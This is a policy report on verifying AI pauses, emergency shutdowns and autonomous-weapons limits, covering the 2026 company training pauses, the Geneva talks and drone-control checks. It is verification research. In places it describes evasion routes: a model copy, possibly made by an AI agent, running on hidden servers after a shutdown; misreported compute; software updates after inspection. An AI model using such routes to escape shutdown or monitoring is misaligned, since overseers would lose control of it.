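COVID-19 tested how well the health reviews predicted performance. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. Higher scores correlated weakly with more deaths, whereas good predictors of performance would have correlated clearly with fewer. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation and 0.31 for the Global Health Security Index, a separate preparedness ranking published shortly before the pandemic. The United States ranked first in that index and later had more than a million COVID-19 deaths.

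The index's apparent usefulness depended on when deaths were counted. In a small sample of the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, also found a positive correlation of 0.52 between scores and deaths early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

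The evaluation seems to predict outcomes better for familiar diseases. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* covered 96 countries and found that the scores had limited value for predicting COVID-19 outcomes, but that higher scores were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Wealth may explain some of that association, since rich countries tend to have both higher scores and better hospitals. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) therefore adjusted for national wealth, age and access to health care in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*.

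An AI emergency would probably resemble COVID-19 more than a familiar disease, because it would be new and the outcome would depend on quick political decisions. Reviews of AI readiness could still be useful for finding missing staff and broken equipment, but governments shouldn't treat a high score as a forecast of how well a response would go. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a similar study of the IAEA's reviews, and there are no past results to compare AI reviews with.

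### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, which gives an idea of what a halt looks like to outsiders.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer, two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic, summer, several weeks | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other training |
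| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | AI agents testing its defences |
| Anthropic, November to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research |

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Amodei, the company's head, said no particular incident had caused the delay.

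None of these pauses was a complete stop, and no outside body appears to have confirmed any of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a planned independent review by METR, but the review would cover the security incidents, not the pause. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's safeguards and said they had not verified its repairs. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. It had not promised daily reports, but a 22-day delay would be far too long under an agreement between rivals.

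Anthropic's delay was even harder to check, because nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, makes this point and adds that no outsider will see the new run begin either. But it reports that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus. This is decent evidence that the company delayed something, because false statements to investors carry legal risk, but a government that lied to another about a pause would not face that risk.

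Outside evaluators may be able to do better next time. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models. METR had already studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast it was developing AI. People with that kind of access could probably tell whether a large run had started, but Beijing might not believe them.

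### What power meters and chips could have shown

A meter on the companies' electricity supply would probably have shown little change. AI chips are expensive, so a company that pauses one project has good reason to use them for another project or for customers. OpenAI used AI agents to test its defences during the September pause. A drop in power would have been good evidence of a halt, but steady power would not have shown whether a project had stopped.

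Sensors on individual chips could have shown more. Kimpson's detector, which recognises training from the current a chip draws, could have raised an alarm if chips reserved for customers had begun training. It would have been much less useful for the chips that Anthropic kept for research, because small experiments involve training too. For those chips, the verifier needs to know how much computation each run uses.

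Suppose a company has 100,000 chips as fast as those in the earlier examples. In six weeks they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for a very large model. If inspectors can account for 95,000 of the chips, the other 5,000 can perform only about 7 × 10²⁴. The inspectors wouldn't know whether the company had planned a larger run for those weeks, but an agreement to halt only requires that no large run takes place.

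Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computation and publish the share used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent when a company slows down. They say the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. A fall from 66 to 20 per cent would still be easily detectable with that error. But if the error means 6 per cent of all computation, a company with a million chips could misreport the work of 60,000 of them. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in five days.

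Stopping a finished model is harder to confirm than stopping its training. A model file of one terabyte fits in the memory of 13 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. B could switch off a data centre with 10,000 chips in front of A's inspectors while a copy of the model kept running on two ordinary servers elsewhere. Satellites would not find those servers, and B itself might not know about the copy if an AI agent had made it.

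### Who holds the switch?

Harack and colleagues expect extreme political difficulties with a jointly held power to shut down AI systems, though it would seem to solve the problem of a government that hesitates. A rival could use the power to disable a country's AI during a war, or to damage its industry. If a few states could veto a shutdown, the power might hardly ever work when needed. They compare this with the UN Security Council, which rarely acts because each permanent member can block a decision.

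The number of approvals required determines whether the greater danger is missing a needed halt or approving an unneeded one. Suppose five states vote on a halt, and each has an 80 per cent chance of approving one that is needed and a 10 per cent chance of approving one that isn't. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Approvals required | Chance of a halt that is needed | Chance of a wrongful halt |
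|---|---|---|
| One of five | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

A threshold of three votes out of five looks like a good compromise only because the states in the example decide independently. If three of them are allies who always vote together, the chance of a wrongful halt rises to 10 per cent and the chance of a needed one falls to 80 per cent. The country that owns the system would also probably vote no whatever the evidence. If only the United States and China voted, requiring both votes would let either country block a halt, while requiring one would let either impose a halt on the other.

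A state could accept a national shutdown power more easily, because no foreigner could use it. Amodei (2026) calls for an American law along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that under his proposal the authorities could block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, if the risk was unacceptable. China could read such a law and see whether American officials ever enforced it, but couldn't make them enforce it.

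Even national powers face resistance. Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. But a power that officials use only in an emergency is a much smaller commitment than a general slowdown, so an administration that rejects a slowdown might still accept an emergency power.

The most promising arrangement may be for each state to control the shutdown of its own AI systems and let the other verify it. State A could ask State B to stop a system, giving its reasons. B would have a fixed time to agree or refuse, and A's inspectors could then check the meters. A could not switch off B's computers itself, so it could not abuse the arrangement in a war. B could still refuse, but A would know within hours.

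### Turning the data centres back on

Without good workload monitoring, outsiders can easily confirm a halt only if all power is cut. But that would also stop the permitted models that hospitals, banks and other customers rely on, and a government would hesitate to order it on uncertain evidence. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that verification tools would let data centres turn back on after a shutdown, making an agreement cheaper and more likely. The author does not claim to be an expert, but the argument is sound. If B could stop training and one suspect model while everything else kept running, a false alarm would do far less harm, so B could act earlier.

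In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested another way to halt development, in which factories would stop making chips capable of training new frontier models and make only inference chips. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years. Inspectors would then mostly have to check what kind of chips a building contained, which is much easier than finding out what the chips were computing. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group say that an evader would need to run hundreds of thousands of the old training chips for months or years while passing them off as an inference service.

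That could suit a long pause but would be too slow for an emergency, since the world would first have to replace its existing chips. It also might not stop a dangerous model that already exists, because running a model is inference. Holliday says the new chips could refuse to run anything but approved models, which would help unless the dangerous model was one of them.

Even with better monitoring, a state could not tell whether a rival's alarm is honest. If state A claims that one of state B's models is dangerous, B would have to stop what may be its best system, and A would gain if it did. B will want to see the evidence first, but the evidence may reveal how A found out. If A withholds some of it, B has less information on which to decide. Daley describes the same conflict for declared training runs, but in an emergency the two governments might have only hours to resolve it.

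## The negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They have agreed on a definition and a list of principles but not on a treaty, and very little in the principles would help one state check on another.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 members include the United States, Russia and China. Separate protocols contain the detailed rules on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has no inspectors, but members exchange reports on compliance and can consult each other if they have doubts.

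The members decide by consensus, so one member can block a proposal that the other 127 support. This gives the major military powers a reason to take part, because nobody can outvote them, but it also lets any of them stop a treaty.

In 2016 the members set up a group of governmental experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the proposals the group discussed ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures at all. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding its nature. This could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could work on the same text. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts adopted their report on the night of 4 September 2026.

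### What the experts agreed

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to an unofficial machine transcript of that meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), he listed a definition, prohibitions and restrictions based on existing law, a requirement of human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

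The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening. An earlier draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) used similar terms. According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. The definition would include a drone that can search a valley and choose which military trucks to hit, even if that is not its main function, but not a drone that can only attack a particular column of trucks chosen by its commander.

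A rule about a weapon's capability is easier to verify than one about its purpose, because engineers can test what the weapon does but not what its designers intended. However, a software update might add the capability after the test.

A weapon isn't illegal just because it fits the definition. Several delegations stressed this in 2025 when they argued for a broad definition of autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

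The definition also leaves out AI that only advises people. Tefera and colleagues describe an American missile strike in February 2026 that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed 168 people by Iran's count. According to an investigation they cite, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform used old data that still listed the school as a military site. If people approved that target, even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike.

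### What a state would have to show

The prohibitions and restrictions rest on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. A state would need several kinds of evidence to prove that it was following the September principles.

| Principle | What a state would have to show | Main difficulty |
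|---|---|---|
| No systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law | A full list of its autonomous weapons, and how reliably each one recognises lawful targets | Other states can't tell whether the list is complete |
| Human control and judgement | Who chose the target or set the limits of an attack, and what that person knew | The orders and records are secret, and the state itself keeps them |
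| Measures to reduce risk | Results of tests in realistic conditions, and how it trained the operators | An enemy could learn which conditions confuse the weapon |
| Legal review | A review of each weapon before use, and of later changes that matter | The state's own lawyers write the review |
| Responsibility and accountability | A named chain of command, and investigations of suspected unlawful attacks | Outsiders may not know that a machine chose the target |

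Human control is particularly hard to prove because it can be indirect. Türkiye told the group that the text doesn't require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act on its own within limits a person has authorised. An outsider would therefore have to examine those limits, such as the area, duration and types of target, and a video of an officer at a screen would prove very little.

Tests can require a lot of work. Suppose a state wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 encounters. By the same arithmetic as for the emergency drills, it would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If it changed the recognition software, it might have to start again. The trials would also have to resemble the places where the army meant to use the drone, because results from an empty desert are a poor guide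 to how it would perform in a town. The draft of July 2026 had called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, but France said after the adoption that the group still had to discuss the technical details of testing.

### What disappeared in the last week

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on weakening the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also applies only humanitarian law, whereas the draft had referred to international law in general.

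These deletions would make compliance harder to check. Traceability means keeping records that let someone reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a target, and an investigator would probably ask for those records first. Without rules on design and development, the principles mostly concern what happens on the battlefield, where outsiders have the least access.

The chair removed another paragraph over the choice between "shall" and "should". In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, and that he thought "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other matters.

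Brazil complained that the group had also diluted the prohibitions. The text no longer clearly recognises the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged states to keep that provision.

The chair's summary of the report doesn't mention inspections. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting, France lists "verification measures" among the contents, probably because of a translation error. The French word *contrôle* can mean either checking or control, and France was apparently describing the provisions on human control. Armenia would have liked the text to address the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons. Rules on exports might have been easier to check than rules on software, because exported weapons have to cross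 a border.

### The November decision

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November after overnight talks. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement but didn't get them, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press.

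Instead, the members gave the expert group two more years. The Turkish news site Anews reports that the group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form in 2028. The group still works by consensus, so any member could block a recommendation for a treaty.

Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The mandate is some progress, since the group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and now has to produce one, but the governments that opposed a treaty have given up very little.

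In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The committee decides by majority, so a few opponents can't block a resolution as they can in the Geneva talks, which work by consensus. But its resolutions don't oblige anyone to negotiate.

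Support for negotiations has grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records 42 states declaring in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 a year later, including 70 CCW members, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty at the November conference. The General Assembly vote measures something slightly different from the campaigners' figures, because a state can vote for an "instrument" without wanting a treaty.

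Seventy members are already a majority of the 128. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which provides for a conference to consider a new protocol if a majority agrees. That could start negotiations, but the conference would presumably face the same demand for consensus.

### Who wants binding rules?

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said existing law fully applies and autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes. A verifier would then have no common standard to apply, because a state could call almost any arrangement human control.

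The United States praised the definition and the passages on human judgement. It wanted a mandate of several years, with more meetings and specialised subgroups, to work out how existing law applies. The Swiss broadcaster RTS reports that the United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement in November. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the Guardian, reports that Russia also obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks.

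Other governments' positions are harder to classify. China supported developing rules within the CCW but did not say what they should contain, and it asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security situations. Türkiye went further and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

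Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, by contrast, wanted to negotiate. Austria told the meeting that another round of deliberation would not settle anything. Singapore also hopes for binding rules but warned that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building the weapons. This is a serious objection to a quick treaty, but waiting is also risky, because armies are buying and using more autonomous systems and may become less willing to give them up.

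The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. In its August paper, it proposed that the rest be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out autonomous attacks on buses. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon strikes.

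The proposal would also make some breaches easier to recognise. If an autonomous weapon destroyed a bus, investigators could see from the wreck that it had hit a forbidden type of target, without knowing who had been on board. They would still need to establish whether the weapon was operating autonomously, and whether it had aimed at the bus or hit it by mistake while aiming at a tank.

Stop Killer Robots wants similar bans on weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control. Its *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, asked them to delete a phrase that presented the proposed measures as additions to states' legal obligations, because the group wanted the measures to become obligations themselves. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, but the mandate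 they got lasts two years and doesn't promise a treaty.

### How states review their own weapons

Without inspections, the main check is each state's review of its own new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

Government lawyers reviewing an autonomous drone would ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at lawful targets and limit its effects. They might approve it with conditions, such as using it only against warships at sea. To answer these questions properly, they would need engineers to explain how the drone recognises a ship and how often it gets this wrong.

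A careful review can stop an unlawful weapon before anyone uses it, but it isn't verification, because no other state takes part. Article 36 doesn't require a state to disclose the result to anyone, so an outsider may learn that a state has a review procedure without learning what it decided about a particular weapon. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own rules.

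Before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye said that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Governments have good reasons to keep that information from an enemy, but a review that nobody else can examine gives a rival almost no assurance.

Software updates also complicate legal reviews. If a drone passes its review and its makers update it a month later to recognise a new type of vehicle, lawyers may need to review it again, because the new vehicle might resemble a civilian one. Repeating the full review may be impractical if updates arrive every week. France and the United States both said the group needed more time to decide how states should review modified weapons.

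The United States proposed voluntary exchanges in which states would tell each other how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, which it said would build confidence and provide transparency. India also wanted states to compare how they carry out the agreed principles. Such exchanges would help states learn whether two armies mean the same thing by "human judgement", but a state could describe its best procedure and omit weapons that had not gone through it.

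Several states could make the exchanges more informative by reviewing the same imaginary weapon. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops during the experts' final session in which delegates discussed the legal questions raised by invented battlefield scenarios. Governments could extend this exercise to a full review and compare their answers. This would expose differences in how they apply the law without revealing a real weapon, though it couldn't show that a government reviews its actual weapons as carefully.

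### Can a ban work without inspectors?

Supporters of a treaty say little about how to verify compliance with it. New Zealand told the September meeting that a binding instrument would set common standards and strengthen compliance, but did not explain who would check. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed measures to help users understand how their weapons function. Such measures are important for control, but they leave each state to check itself.

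Tefera and colleagues regret that so many arms control treaties have no oversight, but they make a good case for signing one anyway. Their example is the convention on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In 2007, a group of states frustrated by the CCW's consensus rule began separate talks in Oslo. They agreed on their goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and let campaigners take part. According to Tefera and colleagues, 111 states signed the resulting convention, which has damaged the reputation of states that still use the weapons.

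The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions openly. The Oslo approach can therefore produce a treaty among willing states without limiting the armies that use the weapons most.

The ban on blinding lasers looks like a better precedent, but armies probably gave up little by accepting it. A 1995 CCW protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and no army is known to have used them widely since, even though the protocol has no inspections. But a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead, and armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Autonomous weapons offer much more, such as attacks that continue when the enemy jams the radio link to the operator.

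The treaty banning anti-personnel mines, signed in Ottawa in 1997, was more demanding. Its members had to destroy their stocks within four years and report on their progress every year. They can also send a fact-finding mission to a member they suspect of cheating, but they never have.

Outsiders can often find out about mines anyway, because mines remain in the ground and injure people. After forces in Yemen laid mines during the uprising of 2011, journalists and campaigners documented them, and the government admitted a violation in 2013. A drone strike leaves much less evidence of a violation, because the crater looks the same whether a person or a computer chose the target.

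Mines are also easier to test. Another CCW protocol requires anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for ordinary detectors to find them, the equivalent of eight grams of iron. Anyone with a mine and a detector can check this. An anti-personnel mine is defined as one set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and the ICRC uses similar language in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But the same camera can recognise tanks or people depending on its software, so taking a drone apart may not show which it was meant to attack.

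Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia and had changed their minds about whether they needed mines. They announced their withdrawal and left legally. Nobody had accused them of cheating, so inspectors could not have kept them in.

These cases support a treaty without inspectors when the weapon is of limited use or breaches are easy to see, but neither is true of autonomous weapons. A treaty might still work among states that don't expect to fight each other, and it could make companies and investors more reluctant to support the worst systems. It would offer much less to two rivals that each suspect the other of gaining an advantage by cheating.

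### Would better checks have brought agreement?

Poor verifiability could explain why the major powers resist. They have the most to lose if a rival keeps a forbidden weapon, and the September principles would give them hardly any way to find out. Complaints about verification are scarce, but that may be because a government that demands inspections abroad has to expect inspectors at home. In Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model, states may also not try to negotiate a limit if the checks it needs would expose too much.

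But the public record fits unwillingness to accept legal limits better than it fits concern about verification. Russia objected that new restrictions are unnecessary and that the weapons have advantages, and it could object to a perfectly verifiable rule on the same grounds. The argument over "negotiate" and "develop" was also about legal commitment, not how many inspectors a state would admit. In the 1963 test-ban talks, by contrast, both sides accepted the idea of a ban and bargained over the number of inspections.

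Russia and the United States pressed for changes to a text that referred to both traceability and reliability, and the final version mentioned neither. These deletions are stronger evidence, because a government that mainly feared cheating should have wanted better records and more traceable weapons. The two governments may have feared that records would reveal military secrets, in which case the trade-off between transparency and security would be relevant again. But they could still have accepted a duty to keep records at home without promising to show them to anyone.

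Tefera and colleagues compare the resistance to binding rules on autonomous weapons with the failure to agree on verification for biological weapons. But the major powers had already accepted a ban on biological weapons when they blocked the protocol for verifying compliance, while several of them have not accepted in Geneva that they need new limits on autonomous weapons.

Better verification would therefore probably not have produced a treaty in November. It would matter more if a major power came to want a limit but was afraid to be the only one keeping it. The talks in 2027 and 2028 could show whether any major power is close to that point, for instance if the United States or Russia offers to accept a restriction provided that the other accepts checks. Neither made such an offer in its September statement.

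## Checking whether a weapon is under human control

Suppose a treaty allows armed drones but requires a person to choose every target and order every attack. State B owns 1,000 drones with two modes. In remote mode, an operator watches the drone's video, picks out a truck and presses a button to fire a missile. In autonomous mode, the drone's computer picks out the truck and fires without an operator's order. The airframe, camera, radio and missile are the same in both modes. On 3 May one of these drones destroys a truck belonging to state A, and A wants to know whether a person ordered the attack.

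Altmann (2024) reports in *Verification Is Possible* that an American government commission on AI has called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, thinks it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack on its own, but he thinks inspectors could establish afterwards whether a person was in control.

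### What photographs, counts and wreckage show

A satellite photograph of B's air base might show how many drones B has and what they carry, but not which mode they use. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, points out that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator is presumably meant to act alone. But a link doesn't show that an operator is in control, because B's drone has a radio link and can attack without using it.

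Counting drone strikes and control consoles gives better clues. If 60 drones hit separate targets within ten seconds and B has 20 control consoles, A has reason to suspect that computers chose some of the targets. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more independent groups than B's operators could handle. But B may have consoles that A hasn't counted, or the operators may have picked the targets before the drones took off.

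Suppose A also shoots down the drone and recovers its memory. Software that recognises trucks would show that the drone might have been able to attack on its own. But B could say that in remote mode the same software draws a box around each truck to help the operator. A stored command to fire wouldn't prove that a person sent it, since a program could have done so.

The best evidence might come from A's own jamming. If A had blocked the radio link for several minutes and the drone still found and hit a moving truck, B would have to explain how a human was in control. B could claim that the operator had selected the truck before the link failed, or that the operator controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable, as some drones allow. A could check the second claim by looking for the cable, which should still be in the field.

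### The software update problem

Suppose B lets inspectors read all the drone's software on Monday, and they find that it can't attack without an order. On Tuesday, B uploads a different version to all 1,000 drones. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

The change from human control to full autonomy may be very small. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann, two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that favours a ban, describe a drone that already finds, tracks and ranks targets for its operator. They write that making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. B could convert all its drones overnight, so even weekly inspections would be too slow.

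Gubrud and Altmann think the inspectors have one advantage, because a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in autonomous mode and B would have difficulty hiding a large test programme. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2013, because an army that has tested its software in combat has less left to test in secret. By 2024 Altmann thought that early models of weapons that search an area for targets might already have been used in Libya and Ukraine. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as causing casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

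B therefore has to prove something that an update can't undo, let inspectors recheck the drone after every update, or prove what happened in each attack. Harack and colleagues describe four approaches that together cover all three options.

### Keeping the AI away from the trigger

B could show that the drone's AI has no way to fire the missile. B would give the hardware design to someone A trusts, such as a neutral inspector, who would check that no connection runs from the AI to the firing mechanism. The inspector would probably also need to examine a real drone and repeat the check in some form for every drone of that type.

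Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggests inspecting less of the drone by dividing it into parts that stay closed and parts that inspectors may examine, which he calls verification zones. The fuel system and the operating system could stay closed, and inspectors would assume that they contain AI. The missile release would be in a verification zone. A short program between the closed parts and this zone would act as a checkpoint, accepting an order to fire only from the operator's link. The navigation AI could still send the missile the truck's coordinates.

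Inspectors would then have to understand one short program instead of everything on the drone. But the checkpoint is software, so B could replace it after the inspection. A physical gap is safer because a software update can't add a missing wire. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the parts of many existing weapons are too interconnected to separate easily, so armies would probably have to introduce the design gradually in new models.

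B could get around either version by running the AI outside the drone. A computer in a van 20 kilometres away could watch the video and transmit the order to fire, and the drone would treat the order as if a human operator had sent it. Harack and colleagues recognise this loophole but note that the drone would have to stay in contact with the van. A could jam the signal, so B would lose one of the main benefits of autonomy.

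The inspection would also reveal a lot unrelated to the treaty. An inspector who traces the wiring to the missile may learn which radio signals the drone accepts and how to block or imitate them. Harack and colleagues consider this kind of proof technically possible but think states are unlikely to agree to the inspections.

Under the INF Treaty, nuclear inspectors used a neutron detector to tell one type of missile from another, with little disruption to the site's work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that inspectors have no comparable measurement for AI. A drone emits no particles that indicate who is allowed to fire, so inspectors can't check this the way they could check a warhead's neutrons without relying on its owner's word.

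### Too little computing power to act alone

B could instead show that the drone's computer is too weak for autonomy. Inspectors would look at the processor, the memory, the connections between them or the power supply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognising trucks takes 5 billion operations per image and the drone's processor can do 20 billion operations a second. The drone can examine four images a second, which might be too few to follow a moving truck. If better software needs only 1 billion operations per image, the same processor can examine 20 images a second, which might be enough. B could upload better software, though not a faster processor, so the treaty would have to lower the limit from time to time.

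Mittelsteadt proposes a cruder version in which inspectors open the drone and look for AI chips. This reveals less than reading the software, because an inspector can't learn much about a chip's design from a quick look. In 2021 he expected most AI systems to be recognisable by their chips within about five years. He also warned that small drones might need only ordinary processors, and recommended the check mainly for deciding which weapons need closer inspection.

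An AI chip is weak evidence of a breach because B might use it for permitted tasks, such as landing or navigating home when A jams the satellite signal. A strict limit on computing power would remove those functions too, so armies would resist it. As with the previous approach, engineers could probably do this, but governments may not tolerate it.

### Proving which model is on board

B may want to keep a powerful computer in the drone and prove that it runs only an approved AI model. The two states would first test the model, perhaps in a neutral data centre. They would then need to show that the model on the drone is the one that passed. In the least speculative method that Harack and colleagues describe, this would work as follows:

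1. Technicians load the approved model onto the drone's chip in a secure facility that both states have inspected.
2. The chip encrypts the model with a secret key that only this drone has.
3. The inspectors record a hash of the encrypted model.
4. Later they compute the hash again. If it matches, nobody has changed the model.

A never sees the model in readable form. The check could also work on the drone that A shot down, if its memory survived, because A needs only the encrypted file to compute the hash. A would then know whether the drone was still carrying the approved model, but not whether B had added a second computer or whether a person gave the order on 3 May.

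Harack and colleagues know of nobody who has built the hardware or the facilities this requires. Their optimistic estimate is that several years of focused effort might be enough. Updates would be slow. If the facility could handle 50 drones a day, installing a new model across the whole fleet would take 20 days. If A changed its camouflage every week during a war, B's drones would always be out of date. A stricter variant would bind each drone to one model for life, which would rule out updates.

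A chip that needs a licence to run a model could be updated more easily, because B would only have to get a new licence for each approved version. But reliable licensing systems for chips don't exist yet.

Mittelsteadt also suggests other ways to spot changes after an inspection. A device on the drone could hash the software from time to time and broadcast the result. Or B could give inspectors a scrambled copy of the software, which still runs but is very hard to read, to compare with the software they find on later visits. But DARPA, the American defence research agency, has said that the best existing methods of scrambling take only about a day to crack.

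His last idea is the closest to the neutron detector. Electronic devices emit faint radio waves as they run, and a sensor could learn the pattern produced by the inspected software and raise an alarm when it changes. In research funded by DARPA, a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But an ageing chip, a nearby power line or a radar jammer could also alter the signal, and a drone at war would encounter many jammers. The drone's owner could also test software changes against the sensor until one went undetected. Harack and colleagues call the idea very speculative.

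All these methods show only that the drone carries the file that passed the test, and the test may be the weaker part of the verification. Some researchers study the inner workings of AI models to explain what each part does, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, their methods are not mature enough to produce evidence all experts would accept. Inspectors would have to rely on trials, and B's model might behave differently in a street the trials didn't include.

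### A sealed record of every attack

The remaining approach is to check how B uses the drone. One way would be to build the rules into the drone's chip. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers already have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes, so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. B's chip could similarly block the drone from firing outside an agreed area. But the checks would take up computing power, B could study the rules on its own chip and look for ways around them, and few armies would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

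Gubrud and Altmann propose keeping records instead. B would have to be able to show, for any attack, that a person had ordered it. For the attack on 3 May, the procedure would go like this:

1. The operator and the commander unlock the console with physical keys that carry their identity codes.
2. The console records the video that the operator sees, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and every command.
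3. The operator orders the attack at 14:03:07. A device on the console computes a hash of the record and adds the time. The authors call the device a "glass box", because anyone may examine its design.
4. The drone fires at 14:03:08. A second glass box on the drone stores that time and a hash of the drone's own data.
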